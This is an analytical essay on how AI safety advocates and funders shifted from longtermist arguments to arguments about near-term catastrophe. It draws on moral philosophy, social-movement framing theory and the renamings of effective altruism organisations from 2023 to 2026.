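# How reframing AI risk around near-term catastrophe shifts research priorities

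## What was the longtermist case for AI safety, and what is the case from near-term catastrophe?

AI safety is research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, with most attention on systems more capable than any that exist yet. Many of the field's early members came from philosophy, computer science and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money or time does the most good. For about a decade, the field's best-known argument was that a disaster with advanced AI could wipe out, or permanently spoil, a future that might otherwise hold trillions of lives. Since 2022, many advocates, funders and organisations have instead led with the argument that AI may soon kill or disempower people who are alive now.

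The older argument for AI safety draws on longtermism, which *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes as roughly the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have in mind thousands or even millions of years, far longer than the decades, or perhaps a century, that people usually mean when they call for long-term thinking about poverty or the climate. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the stronger claim that impact on the far future, which it takes to begin about a hundred years from now, is the most important feature of what people do today.

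### The two arguments

Both arguments start from the same two claims.

1. Advanced AI could cause a disaster for humanity as a whole.
2. Work done now can lower the chance of that disaster.

The longtermist case then adds three more.

3. If humanity avoids the disaster, the people still to come will, in expectation, vastly outnumber the people alive now, and their lives will on the whole be good.
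4. Those lives count for as much as present ones, and it would be an enormous loss if they never happened.
5. Even a very small cut in the probability of so large a loss is worth more than almost anything else the same money could buy.

The case from near-term catastrophe replaces those three with these.

6. The disaster could come within years or a few decades.
7. Its probability is substantial, on the order of one percent or more.
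8. It would kill or disempower people already alive, whose interests almost everyone agrees count.

Both conclude that society should put much more effort into AI safety.

Claim 4 has two parts, which people often conflate. The first is that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Many people would accept this. The second, stronger part is that it is itself a loss if future people never exist. Someone can agree that a person in the year 3000 matters as much as a person today and still deny that anyone loses out if that future person never exists. Philosophers call such views "person-affecting" because they hold, roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. The longtermist case needs the second part as well as the first.

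Greaves and MacAskill's arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on that thought. Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, which they regard as highly conservative because expert judgment tends to fall between 1% and 10%. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce that risk by at least 1%, or 0.001 percentage points. With 10²⁴ expected future beings, their main estimate, each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ beings, which assumes no space settlement and no conscious machines, $100 still does as much good as saving 100 lives. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence guides the AI figures.

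If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today instead of the future beings, the same $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what the bednets save. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 10%, with nothing else changed, increases that to 0.8. This estimate is crude, partly because many people alive now will die before the century ends, so the date of the catastrophe matters as well as its probability. But it shows that an advocate who stops counting unborn people needs a higher probability and an earlier date to make up for the smaller number of lives at stake.

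The two cases are therefore open to different objections. Most critics of the longtermist case attack its moral assumptions. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists some of their options: denying that creating happy people is a benefit, refusing to let tiny probabilities of huge payoffs decide the matter, discounting the well-being of future people, or putting present duties first. Thorstad himself objects to the arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives, so that cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this calculation counts the risk only once, although humanity faces it again every century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting the billion years that Bostrom imagines, humanity would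 need a risk per century of about two in a million, far below the 15 to 20 percent that many longtermists estimate for this century.

If existential risk stayed at 20 percent per century, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, and preventing one catastrophe would gain only a short time before the next. Longtermists can reply that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level (the "Time of Perils" hypothesis). The longtermist case therefore also relies on an assumption, usually unstated, about how safe the world will be afterwards. The near-term case doesn't need this assumption, because a person who survives 2035 gains the rest of their life, whatever happens in 2400. Pessimism about every future century thus weakens the longtermist case but leaves the near-term case largely unaffected.

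In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley raise a political objection to the best-known longtermist argument. If the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule cuts in risk, and voters will not accept that.

The newer case can instead be challenged on its facts. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made this point in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a 2022 essay for his newsletter, Slow Boring. He imagines that somebody studying a bednet programme discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to drive humanity extinct within the lifetime of people now living. The researcher would have to convince others that the parasite was real, but nobody would need to share the worldview that had led to the study. Yglesias thinks AI is similar,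 because the empirical claim is contentious but acting on it, if it is true, is not philosophically controversial. That seems right when the probability of extinction is very high. At lower probabilities the moral question returns, because AI safety then has to compete with bednets. The newer case would also lose most of its force if the danger turned out to be eighty years off, whereas the longtermist case would lose very little.

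### Why "existential risk" still points to the far future

Some advocates dropped the word "longtermism" and kept "existential risk". This changes less than it appears to, because the definition of existential risk includes the long-term future. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom applied the term to outcomes that would either end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Joe Carlsmith, an AI risk researcher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told a Harvard audience in 2022 that existential risk "just refers to" the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential.

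Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why specialists do not define the term as human extinction, though that definition is simpler and many people use it. Humanity will go extinct at some point, so only premature extinction could be the catastrophe. Some outcomes in which humanity survives also look about as bad over the long run, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world forever. In both cases, most of the loss is spread across the whole of the future, and the immediate deaths are a small part of it.

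A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of the people alive, whether or not humanity recovers. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths, while one question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses a 10% fall in population. Global and existential catastrophes overlap, but neither category contains the other.

| Event | Global catastrophe (5 billion deaths)? | Existential catastrophe? |
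|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies within a year, and no intelligent successors follow | Yes | Yes |
| Six billion people die, and the survivors rebuild over 3,000 years | Yes | No |
| A permanent worldwide dictatorship takes power with few deaths | No | Yes |
| AI systems kill everyone, then found a vast and happy civilisation of their own | Yes | Perhaps not |

The last row follows from the definition, though it looks perverse. Greaves observes that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the new beings have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. It would still be as bad as anything could be for the people the AI systems killed.

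The definitions can differ greatly in practice. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 percent. The second figure is fifty times the first because, by his estimates, humanity would eventually recover from nearly all such wars.

Part of the confusion comes from conflating when a catastrophe happens with how long its harm lasts. An AI takeover in 2030 would happen soon, but its harm would extend millions of years into the future. "Near-term existential risk" is therefore a coherent phrase, and a longtermist can worry about next year as much as anyone else. A speaker who means "this may kill you" would be clearer saying "extinction" or "global catastrophe".

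### Three versions of the newer case

The most drastic version of the near-term case is that AI could soon cause human extinction. Yglesias describes AI researchers who see a significant chance that current research programmes will lead to human extinction within 20 to 40 years. Nanda, in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, thought at least a 1% chance of this happening within one's lifetime was enough to justify acting. Some advocates also include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future to AI systems. Longtermists consider disempowerment comparable to extinction because it is permanent. If only the people alive now count, how bad it is depends on how they would fare, which could be terribly or tolerably.

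A second version relies only on the risk of mass death. Shulman and Thornley note that a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI disaster would be terrible both because billions of people might die and because civilisation might never recover. They argue that the risk of those deaths alone justifies far more government spending. They use cost-benefit analysis, in which governments compare a policy's cost with the money value of its benefits, including deaths avoided. For the sake of argument, they also adopt the present-people view, on which only the interests of people now alive count. For AI, they treat Ord's estimate of existential risk, 10 percent over a century, as the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. But the dictatorship in the table would be an existential catastrophe without killing that many people, and the estimate can be used this way only if nearly all existential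 catastrophes from AI would.

This version also deliberately leaves out what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which are projects that do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges designed to help civilisation rebuild. The present-people view gives almost no reason to pay for such projects.

Campaigners often group the catastrophic risks with harms that people already feel, such as losing a job to an AI system. Arguments about both emphasize people alive today, but they are logically independent. A person could be certain that AI is destroying jobs and think the extinction scenario absurd, or the reverse. The argument about present harms doesn't require a forecast of disaster, and it rests on ordinary evidence that economists and courts know how to handle.

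### Morals, forecasts and wording

When an organisation stops talking about future generations, it may have changed its moral premises, its beliefs about when an AI catastrophe might happen and how likely it is, or only its public wording. Any of these can change without the others.

People's moral views can have little effect on their plans. Nanda, an AI safety researcher, is sympathetic to person-affecting views and does not really identify as a longtermist, but he sees basically no important implications for what he does. Forecasts can also change without any change in moral views. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, and by 2022 Cotra had moved it to 2040, according to the Slow Boring essay. A group can also rewrite its website without changing what it believes.

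A group may shift its focus to near-term catastrophe because it expects catastrophe sooner, because it no longer counts future people, or because it has found better words for the same views. These changes can look the same in a leaflet, but they give reasons for different behaviour. Someone who now expects catastrophe ten years sooner should probably abandon projects that need fifteen years. Someone who stops counting future people should lose interest in refuges. A group that has only changed its wording has no reason to change its projects, although the new wording may change who comes to work on them.

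### Frames, and how movements fit them to an audience

Sociologists who study social movements describe this kind of change in terms of frames. A frame is a shared account of a problem and of why and how to act on it. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the research, divides framing into three tasks: diagnosis, which identifies the problem and assigns blame; prescription, or "prognostic framing", which proposes a remedy and a plan; and motivation, which gives people a reason to join in. Some of the studies it reviews suggest that diagnosis narrows the remedies that a movement finds reasonable. If so, a new diagnosis could lead to agenda drift, a gradual, unintended change in what a movement works on.

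The longtermist and near-term cases for AI safety share broadly the same diagnosis, that companies and states are racing to build systems whose goals nobody knows how to set reliably. They also began with the same prescription of technical research and rules for developers. They differ in how they motivate people to act. Benford's study of the American nuclear disarmament movement found that activists drew on four kinds of motive: how severe the danger was, how urgent it was, whether action could work, and whether acting was a duty. The longtermist case relies mainly on severity and duty, while the near-term case relies mainly on severity and urgency. The disarmament activists also combined severity with urgency, but the more they stressed how grave and how close nuclear war was, the less able they felt to prevent it, and they compensated by appealing to duty.

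Reframing means changing a movement's shared account, either because beliefs have changed or to win support. Benford and Snow distinguish two kinds of dispute within a movement. In a "frame dispute", members disagree about what reality is or will be, and in a "frame resonance dispute", they disagree about how to present it to mobilise the most people. An argument over whether AI could cause extinction by 2040 is a frame dispute, while an argument over whether to say so on a poster is a frame resonance dispute. A movement that confuses the two risks damaging its internal epistemics, meaning how well it forms, tests and corrects its beliefs.

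*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) described four ways organisations bring their frames into line with the people they hope to recruit. The paper defined alignment as a link that makes a person's interests, values and beliefs congruent with an organisation's activities, goals and ideology (quoted in Snow and Benford, 2000).

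- **Bridging** connects two frames that already agree but have had no contact, as when an AI safety group approaches supporters of nuclear arms control.
- **Amplification** picks out and strengthens a value that the audience already holds, as when a speaker asks parents whether their children will live to grow up.
- **Extension** takes in concerns beyond the movement's own because potential supporters care about them, as when a group founded to prevent extinction begins to campaign on lost jobs.
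- **Transformation** replaces an old understanding with a new one, as when a campaigner persuades people who see AI as ordinary software to see it as a possible rival to humanity.

The move from the longtermist case to the case from near-term catastrophe most resembles amplification, because advocates of the newer case appeal to a belief most people already hold, that it is bad when living people die. Longtermists were attempting something closer to transformation, since they asked their audience to accept an unfamiliar view about the value of people who may never exist. Benford and Snow remark that amplification seems particularly relevant to movements whose supporters are very unlike the people they hope to benefit. Longtermism was an extreme case, because none of its main beneficiaries had been born. Advocates of the newer case remove this difference by telling supporters that they are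 the beneficiaries themselves.

The fit is imperfect. An audience that has never taken AI takeover seriously has to change its view of the world before any appeal to survival can work, so reaching it still requires transformation. Campaigns about jobs are clearly extension, which set off disputes over ideological purity, efficiency and turf in several of the movements that Benford and Snow review.

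## When did organisations change their argument, and why?

People inside effective altruism were making the newer argument for more than a year before the movement's large organisations changed any names. Nanda published his post in February 2022, soon after he started work at the AI company Anthropic, and wrote it for people who run introductory courses on effective altruism. He thought they lost newcomers by opening with contested moral philosophy when his 1% threshold for AI, or a 0.1% chance of extinction from a natural or engineered pandemic, would be reason enough to act. (His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%.) He conceded that both claims sound weird and that newcomers should be sceptical. That was partly why he wanted to drop the other premises, since each one could lose more listeners. He also acknowledged that the shorter argument may fail with people who reject those probabilities.

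On 6 April 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander posted *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Alexander (2022) complained that the term "long-termism" was taking over the movement's branding. The Long-Term Future Fund already existed, the FTX Future Fund had just launched, and the philosopher William MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for longtermism. Longtermists were opening with the moral status of people in the year 30,000, but Alexander preferred to start from Cotra's report, which gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. On those numbers he could warn anyone under about fifty that AI might kill them and everyone they knew.

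Alexander also asked whether the two moral views ever lead to different decisions. He imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of stopping a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to somebody who ignores later generations, while a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance of stopping the war. But the two options balance only because Alexander assumed that the poverty programme was certain to work, and he doubted that funders often face such a choice. His advice applied only to conversations with non-philosophers, and he thought that philosophers whose real motive was longtermism should say so.

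At that point the institutions were still moving towards the older term, "longtermism". In August 2022 Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and Giving What We Can, which encourages giving to effective charities, started a Longtermism Fund. Their launch post offered it to "donors interested in longtermism". As the first reviews of his book came in, MacAskill commented on Alexander's post, suggesting that both ideas be promoted to see which caught on. He leaned towards longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

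The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and the FTX Future Fund had been explicitly longtermist, so the collapse was especially embarrassing for longtermists. At the end of the same month, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ordinary voters and their governments began paying attention to AI. Because the two events came so close together, dates alone are not enough to tell which of them influenced a renaming in 2023.

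### The renamings of 2023

Claire Zabel led the team at Open Philanthropy that funded recruiting and training people to work on longtermist problems. In June 2023 she published *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), a memo she had first written in July 2022 for a retreat. She proposed that recruiters who cared about existential risk should talk more about it and less about effective altruism or longtermism. She wanted only a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years, and she still thought both terms were useful for the specific things they refer to.

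Her team was then called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". It became "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", probably between June and November 2023. Open Philanthropy describes global catastrophic risks as those that could endanger billions of people.

The Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund by November 2023, when Townsend (2023) assessed it for Giving What We Can in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*. Giving What We Can had also renamed one of its own cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks" and set up a corresponding Risks and Resilience Fund.

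The descriptions of Longview's fund changed more gradually than its name. After the renaming, Giving What We Can recommended the fund to donors interested in reducing global catastrophic risk, but still described the grantees as working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity. Giving What We Can's later page, *Longview Philanthropy*, describes the fund as addressing "global security risks from emerging technologies". In the page's sentence about how Longview judges cost-effectiveness, "the most impactful longtermist organisations" has become "the most impactful organisations". Further down the page, an answer about other funders still refers to "other longtermist projects".

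Tom Barnes objected on 27 November 2023. Barnes (2023), in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), listed five signs of a change over roughly the previous six months:

- the new name of Open Philanthropy's team
- Zabel's post
- Giving What We Can's new fund
- the new name of Longview's fund
- his own conversations with people in the field

Barnes guessed that worries about longtermism's public image explained almost all of the change in argument. He expected the change to attract more money and people, which longtermists should welcome. He still disliked it, partly because talk of global catastrophes hides the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing everyone, and partly because it felt somewhat deceptive to persuade people with a reason that isn't one's own.

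Barnes's five signs are not fully independent. Two come from Open Philanthropy. Longview and Giving What We Can had created their fund together, and Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, told Barnes in a reply that Zabel's post was among those that had persuaded his organisation. Townsend later joined the team Zabel had led. The evidence for a general shift in 2023 therefore comes mostly from a small circle of people who read each other's work. That circle was influential, though. The renamed team reports on its page more than 1,270 grants, worth over $440 million.

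### From AGI in 2025 to the funds of 2026

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but still covered many others. In early 2025 it decided to put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the most economically valuable kinds of mental work. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* sets out the plan. Staff would keep existing material online but set a far higher bar for new material on other topics. They would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and less to build the effective altruism community.

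Later that year Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

The public funds followed in 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 small grants since 2017, would close and a Transformative AI Fund would open. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that Longview is closing that fund too, because running a public fund takes sustained attention and its staff are better placed to advise major donors. Giving What We Can had relied on these two funds for its recommendations. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says its researchers will look for replacements that suit donors with "a diversity of worldviews".

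Judging only by their names, organisations have steadily moved away from the long term, but the reasons given for those names are much more mixed.

| Year | Old name | New name | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | Zabel, on the choice of term: closer to what outreach staff cared about |
| 2023 | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | None on Giving What We Can's page |
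| 2023 | Creating a better future (cause area) | Reducing global catastrophic risks | Room for donors with different moral views |
| 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Navigating Transformative AI | Benefits as well as dangers; a false impression of hostility to technology |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | More work with outside donors; confusion with OpenAI and the Open Society Foundations |
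| 2026 | Long-Term Future Fund | Transformative AI Fund | A new team should earn its own reputation |

The last two changes have little to do with the argument for AI safety. Coefficient Giving told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that its relationship with effective altruism would not change. The Long-Term Future Fund's stated remit was broadly longtermist, but its managers had been making grants mostly on AI risk for several years, so the new name describes what the fund was already doing.

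### Did FTX cause it?

Nanda, Alexander and Zabel had all made the argument before FTX collapsed, so it did not originate as a way for longtermists to distance themselves from FTX. Barnes attributed the change to public relations, but Zabel replied under Barnes's post two days later, "This isn't mostly a PR thing for me", and cited the draft from summer 2022 as evidence.

The memo is good evidence of Zabel's thinking, but it doesn't establish why her team changed its name a year later. Reputation is also part of the argument in the published version, where Zabel wrote that effective altruism had lost most or all of its advantage in public image over existential risk. She also thought separate brands might help people working on global health and animal welfare, some of whom felt that the longtermists were damaging their reputations.

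A concern for public relations need not have come from FTX, either. Alexander had recommended the change in April 2022, partly to forestall accusations of coldness towards people who are suffering now. It is unclear whether the new wording was better public relations. MacAskill, in his reply to Alexander, cited tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk. When the researchers asked which of about ten risks the government should prepare for, AI came last. But "global catastrophic risk", the label Open Philanthropy and Giving What We Can chose, did better than "existential risk". Neither Zabel nor Townsend mentions the tests. David Moss of Rethink Priorities told Barnes in November 2023 that he knew of no study that had compared the approaches directly, so anybody who dropped longtermism to win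 support was largely guessing.

FTX's collapse seems to have delayed the change at 80,000 Hours. It began a long period of interim leadership, which 80,000 Hours says made ambitious plans harder until Niel Bowerman became permanent chief executive in January 2024.

The FTX scandal may still explain when other organisations changed their argument. Longview and Giving What We Can put "longtermism" in a fund's name in August 2022, months after Alexander had advised against the word, and had dropped the word by November 2023. The scandal probably had something to do with that. But Townsend denied that his organisation's own relabelling was about public relations, and ChatGPT was also released between those dates.

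### Shorter forecasts

Zabel told Barnes that further updates towards shorter AI timelines had moved her "substantially" towards talking about global catastrophic risk. If AGI is close, more of the people doing outreach just want to talk about AI, and having to discuss the far future first gets in their way. Her memo had made the related point that ten years earlier such risks looked remote or unlikely, so people were more likely to need longtermism to care about them.

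80,000 Hours gave the same kind of reason in 2025. Its staff thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. To the question of whether the new strategy meant new values, it answered "No — not at all". This is among the clearest cases on record of an organisation changing its forecast but not its moral views.

The forecast has since moved back a little. Until January 2026, the website's version of the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. It now says "within the next decade", with a footnote explaining that staff think 2030 to 2035 is more likely than any earlier date. The strategy did not change, which isn't very surprising because a few years' delay still leaves AGI well within the careers of the people 80,000 Hours advises.

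The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, moved in the other direction. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (12 March 2026), Alexander Berger admits that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and that he had once doubted whether work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The two main reasons it gives are shorter forecasts and a wave of new philanthropic money that may soon arrive. Zabel now leads a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years.

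Shorter forecasts therefore explain the concentration on AI since 2025 rather well, but they are less helpful in explaining why people stopped saying "longtermism" in 2023. The forecast Alexander quoted came from a report that was already two years old. Expecting a catastrophe sooner also gives longtermists no reason to abandon longtermism, though it does allow other people to reach the same conclusion without it.

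### People who were never longtermists

Townsend said Giving What We Can changed its label because his colleagues wanted a category that donors could support from different starting points. One donor might want to safeguard future generations, while another might think the catastrophes of the next few decades are large and preventable enough that working on them is the best way to help people alive today. Townsend described the new label as a kind of superset, and said his team would still recommend projects that only make sense to a longtermist. He finds longtermism very compelling himself, and told Barnes that the wider move away from it had disappointed him.

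Vanessa, a technical AI safety researcher who posts under her first name, objected to how Barnes framed the question. She thought that talk of public relations implied that longtermists do all the real work and then find a gentler way to present it to outsiders. She was not a longtermist herself, and she expected more people like her to join the field. She saw the new wording as a way to build a coalition with colleagues, some of whom already worked in AI safety.

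Barnes asked whether an impartial donor who gives longtermism almost no weight would do more good by funding work on AI than by funding animal welfare or global health, which he took to be the crux. Vanessa said yes, and added that the case also applies to people who aren't impartial, because a disaster that kills nearly everyone would kill most of any group they favour. Whether she is right about the impartial donor depends on calculations that neither of them did in the thread. Her reply does count against Barnes on the question of motives, because someone who never held the longtermist view cannot be hiding it. Nanda had described himself in much the same way in 2022, so there were people like her before the renamings began.

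The undated forum essay *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* goes further, arguing that most high-priority work doesn't need longtermism as a motive, and that where it might, people would do better to discuss concrete features of the world than the abstract framework.

### The political audience after ChatGPT

In her memo, Zabel wrote that people working on policy problems in the US government need to look respectable, and that it is awkward for them to share a movement with people who want to discuss whether insects are sentient. She also listed changes since 2012 that made a direct appeal to existential risk more likely to succeed, including visible progress in AI and respected institutions' poor handling of COVID-19. When she published the memo in 2023, she added a note that AI progress had become far more apparent and now seemed a stronger consideration than the others.

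Organisations were turning towards governments by then. Longview gave over half of the Emerging Challenges Fund's 2024 allocation to civil society groups that were helping to draft the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, and it favours grantees whose case a range of donors can understand. One of 80,000 Hours' reasons for its new strategy was that laws and norms on AI were not yet in place. A name like "Emerging Challenges" is obviously useful to a fund that pays for work on European regulation. But this evidence is circumstantial, and neither Zabel nor Townsend told Barnes that a political audience had prompted the new wording.

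Concern about how outsiders saw the work is much clearer in the 2025 renaming of the AI programme. Open Philanthropy explained that some people wrongly thought it opposed AI development, or technological progress generally, and that it wanted to correct them. The word "risks" in the old name was now causing trouble, and longtermism was not part of the explanation.

### Why the shift was not one-way

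The same announcement does not fully fit the claim that everyone moved from the far future to imminent disaster. Open Philanthropy wanted a name broad enough to cover the benefits of advanced AI, and it was considering projects aimed at "better futures", which try to make the future go very well once humanity has avoided catastrophe. Longtermists have the strongest reasons to care about that goal. But the programme's staff said their view of the danger had not changed. They still thought human extinction through loss of control was "scarily plausible", and they expected risk reduction to remain the vast majority of their grantmaking.

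EA Funds similarly puts catastrophic risk first in its Transformative AI Fund, but also allows for work on flourishing futures and the possible sentience of digital minds, which it expects to account for a small minority of grants.

Some people doubted from the start that there was a shift. Arepo, another commenter on Barnes's post, pointed out in 2023 that a group of effective altruist organisations still seemed to favour longtermist projects, and that the Long-Term Future Fund had survived when a fund for global health had not. The Long-Term Future Fund's closure in 2026 weakens that example, though the managers' reasons for closing it had nothing to do with giving up on the long term.

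80,000 Hours is stronger evidence. It currently focuses on what it calls existential-scale problems from advanced AI, and its *Half-year update* promised a new edition of its career guide in May 2026, with a chapter on why AI is the most pressing issue facing society. But the strategy it published that month includes the foundational assumption that improving the prospects of all future generations is "among the most morally important things we can do", and links to an article on longtermism (80,000 Hours, 2026).

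The two versions of 80,000 Hours' 2025 announcement also differ. In the Effective Altruism Forum version, the organisation said it still used "EA values" to set priorities. The equivalent passage on its website refers to the organisation's own core values, which effective altruism has "deeply informed", and lists "concern for future generations" among the ideas that remain useful. The forum version's list does not mention future generations. So on the website, the editors toned down the movement's name and made the longtermist idea more explicit, the reverse of what Barnes had described.

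Coefficient Giving has meanwhile added work that fits neither argument. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises $10–30 million from Coefficient Giving for research on how transformative AI will affect people in low- and middle-income countries. Suggested topics include how global health funders should revise their priorities and how poorer countries can adapt if AI disrupts their labour markets. The money is meant to help people who are mostly alive now, and the harms it addresses fall well short of a global catastrophe.

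## When a movement changes its argument, do its goals change too?

An organisation that changes only its public wording may still end up changing its projects, because a new argument brings in new supporters, who often have their own ideas about what should be done. Sociologists have found some convincing examples of this in other movements, but very little evidence about how common it is.

### How a diagnosis can become an agenda

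Road deaths make a simple illustration. Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, lists several frames that other researchers had identified, including one about killer drunk drivers, one about car safety and one about road design. A campaign that settled on drunk drivers might develop like this:

1. Campaigners blame drunk drivers for the deaths and say little about cars or roads.
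2. Arrests and longer sentences now look like the obvious remedies. Crash barriers look beside the point, although they would save some of the same lives.
3. People who already wanted more arrests and longer sentences offer their support. Police chiefs lend the campaign their authority, and legislators who favour tough sentencing find it some money.
4. Campaign groups hire staff for the work that has backing. A few years later, a group that wanted to switch to crash barriers would have to retrain or dismiss people, and might lose its funders.

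Nobody in this story has to act in bad faith, or even notice that the agenda is changing.

Benford and Snow cautiously support only the link between the first two steps. They call it an empirical question and cite three studies, including Benford's own on the nuclear disarmament movement, in which groups' diagnoses tended to match their remedies. A match also doesn't show which came first. Activists may blame drunk drivers because they already want longer sentences, in which case the remedy determined the diagnosis.

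Other studies in the same review suggest that the link between a movement's argument and its goals is weak. Disarmament groups agreed that nuclear war was the danger, but disagreed about whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, or one or both superpowers. American opponents of the death penalty split into campaigners who wanted to abolish it and lawyers who tried to save their clients one at a time. Their shared objection to executions didn't by itself determine which remedy they pursued.

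The most systematic study that Benford and Snow found is Cress and Snow's 2000 comparison of 15 organisations that campaigned for homeless people in eight American cities, which examined why some won more than others. QCApro's *Outcomes of Homeless Social Movement Organizations*, the documentation for a software package that includes their data, lists the conditions they coded as present or absent, including whether an organisation was viable, used disruptive tactics, had sympathetic allies and offered a clear diagnosis of the problem. Cress and Snow found six combinations of conditions that led to success. A clear diagnosis, a clear remedy or both appeared most consistently, and no other condition appeared in more than three combinations.

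This is decent evidence that a clear account of the problem helps a group win concessions, though 15 organisations are few for a comparison with this many conditions. But Cress and Snow were explaining what the organisations won and did not test whether their goals changed, so the result bears only indirectly on drift. If clear accounts help win concessions, groups have a reason to simplify theirs, and they may lose some of their aims in doing so.

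An older line of research studies organisations rather than arguments. Robert Michels studied European socialist parties before the First World War and concluded that their leaders came to care more about preserving the party than about changing society. Sociologists call this goal displacement. In 1966 Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash set out the model, which they traced to Michels and Max Weber. In this model, a movement organisation acquires money and a secure place in society, and successors replace its charismatic founders. A bureaucracy then forms, and the organisation comes to accept the society it had set out to change.

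Zald and Ash thought this account was too narrow. Organisations also respond to the public mood, to rival groups and to their own successes and failures. Under some conditions they split, merge, disappear or become more radical.

Goal displacement can happen without any change of argument, so it is a rival explanation for many apparent cases of drift. If an AI safety group drops a difficult project soon after changing the argument on its website, it may have done so because of the new argument or because it needed to pay its staff.

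The four steps also fit the recent change in AI safety imperfectly. The longtermist and near-term cases share broadly the same diagnosis, so moving from one to the other should have little direct effect on which remedies look reasonable, except to rule out those that would take too long. Goals are more likely to start drifting at the third step, if the newer argument attracts governments, donors or campaigners who already have remedies in mind.

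### Four movements that changed their argument

| Movement | Earlier argument | Newer argument | What it gained | What happened to the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against women, United States, 1990s | Violence results from women's unequal position and helps to maintain it | Violence against women is a serious crime | A federal law with support from both parties | More prosecution, and weaker support for measures that didn't fit the crime argument |
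| Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | Using the bomb without warning will start an arms race | Atomic war could destroy American cities | Civilian control of atomic energy at home | International control failed, and the United States built more bombs |
| Climate campaigners, from 2018 | Warming does more harm the further it goes | Twelve years remain to prevent disaster | A simple, urgent slogan | More emphasis on dated targets, with the main goal unchanged |
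| Opponents of nuclear weapons, 2010–17 | Nuclear states should reduce their arsenals by agreement | Nobody could cope with the human consequences of a nuclear explosion | A treaty banning the weapons | A ban came first, without the nuclear states |

American feminists had long argued that rape and domestic violence were products of inequality, and that addressing them required changes in culture and the family as well as in the law. From 1990 a coalition of feminists worked with Congress on the Violence Against Women Act, which became law in 1994. In *Carceral and Intersectional Feminism in Congress*, Whittier examined how people argued for the Act. She compiled all 31 committee hearings on it between 1990 and 2012 and analysed the language of 13 in detail.

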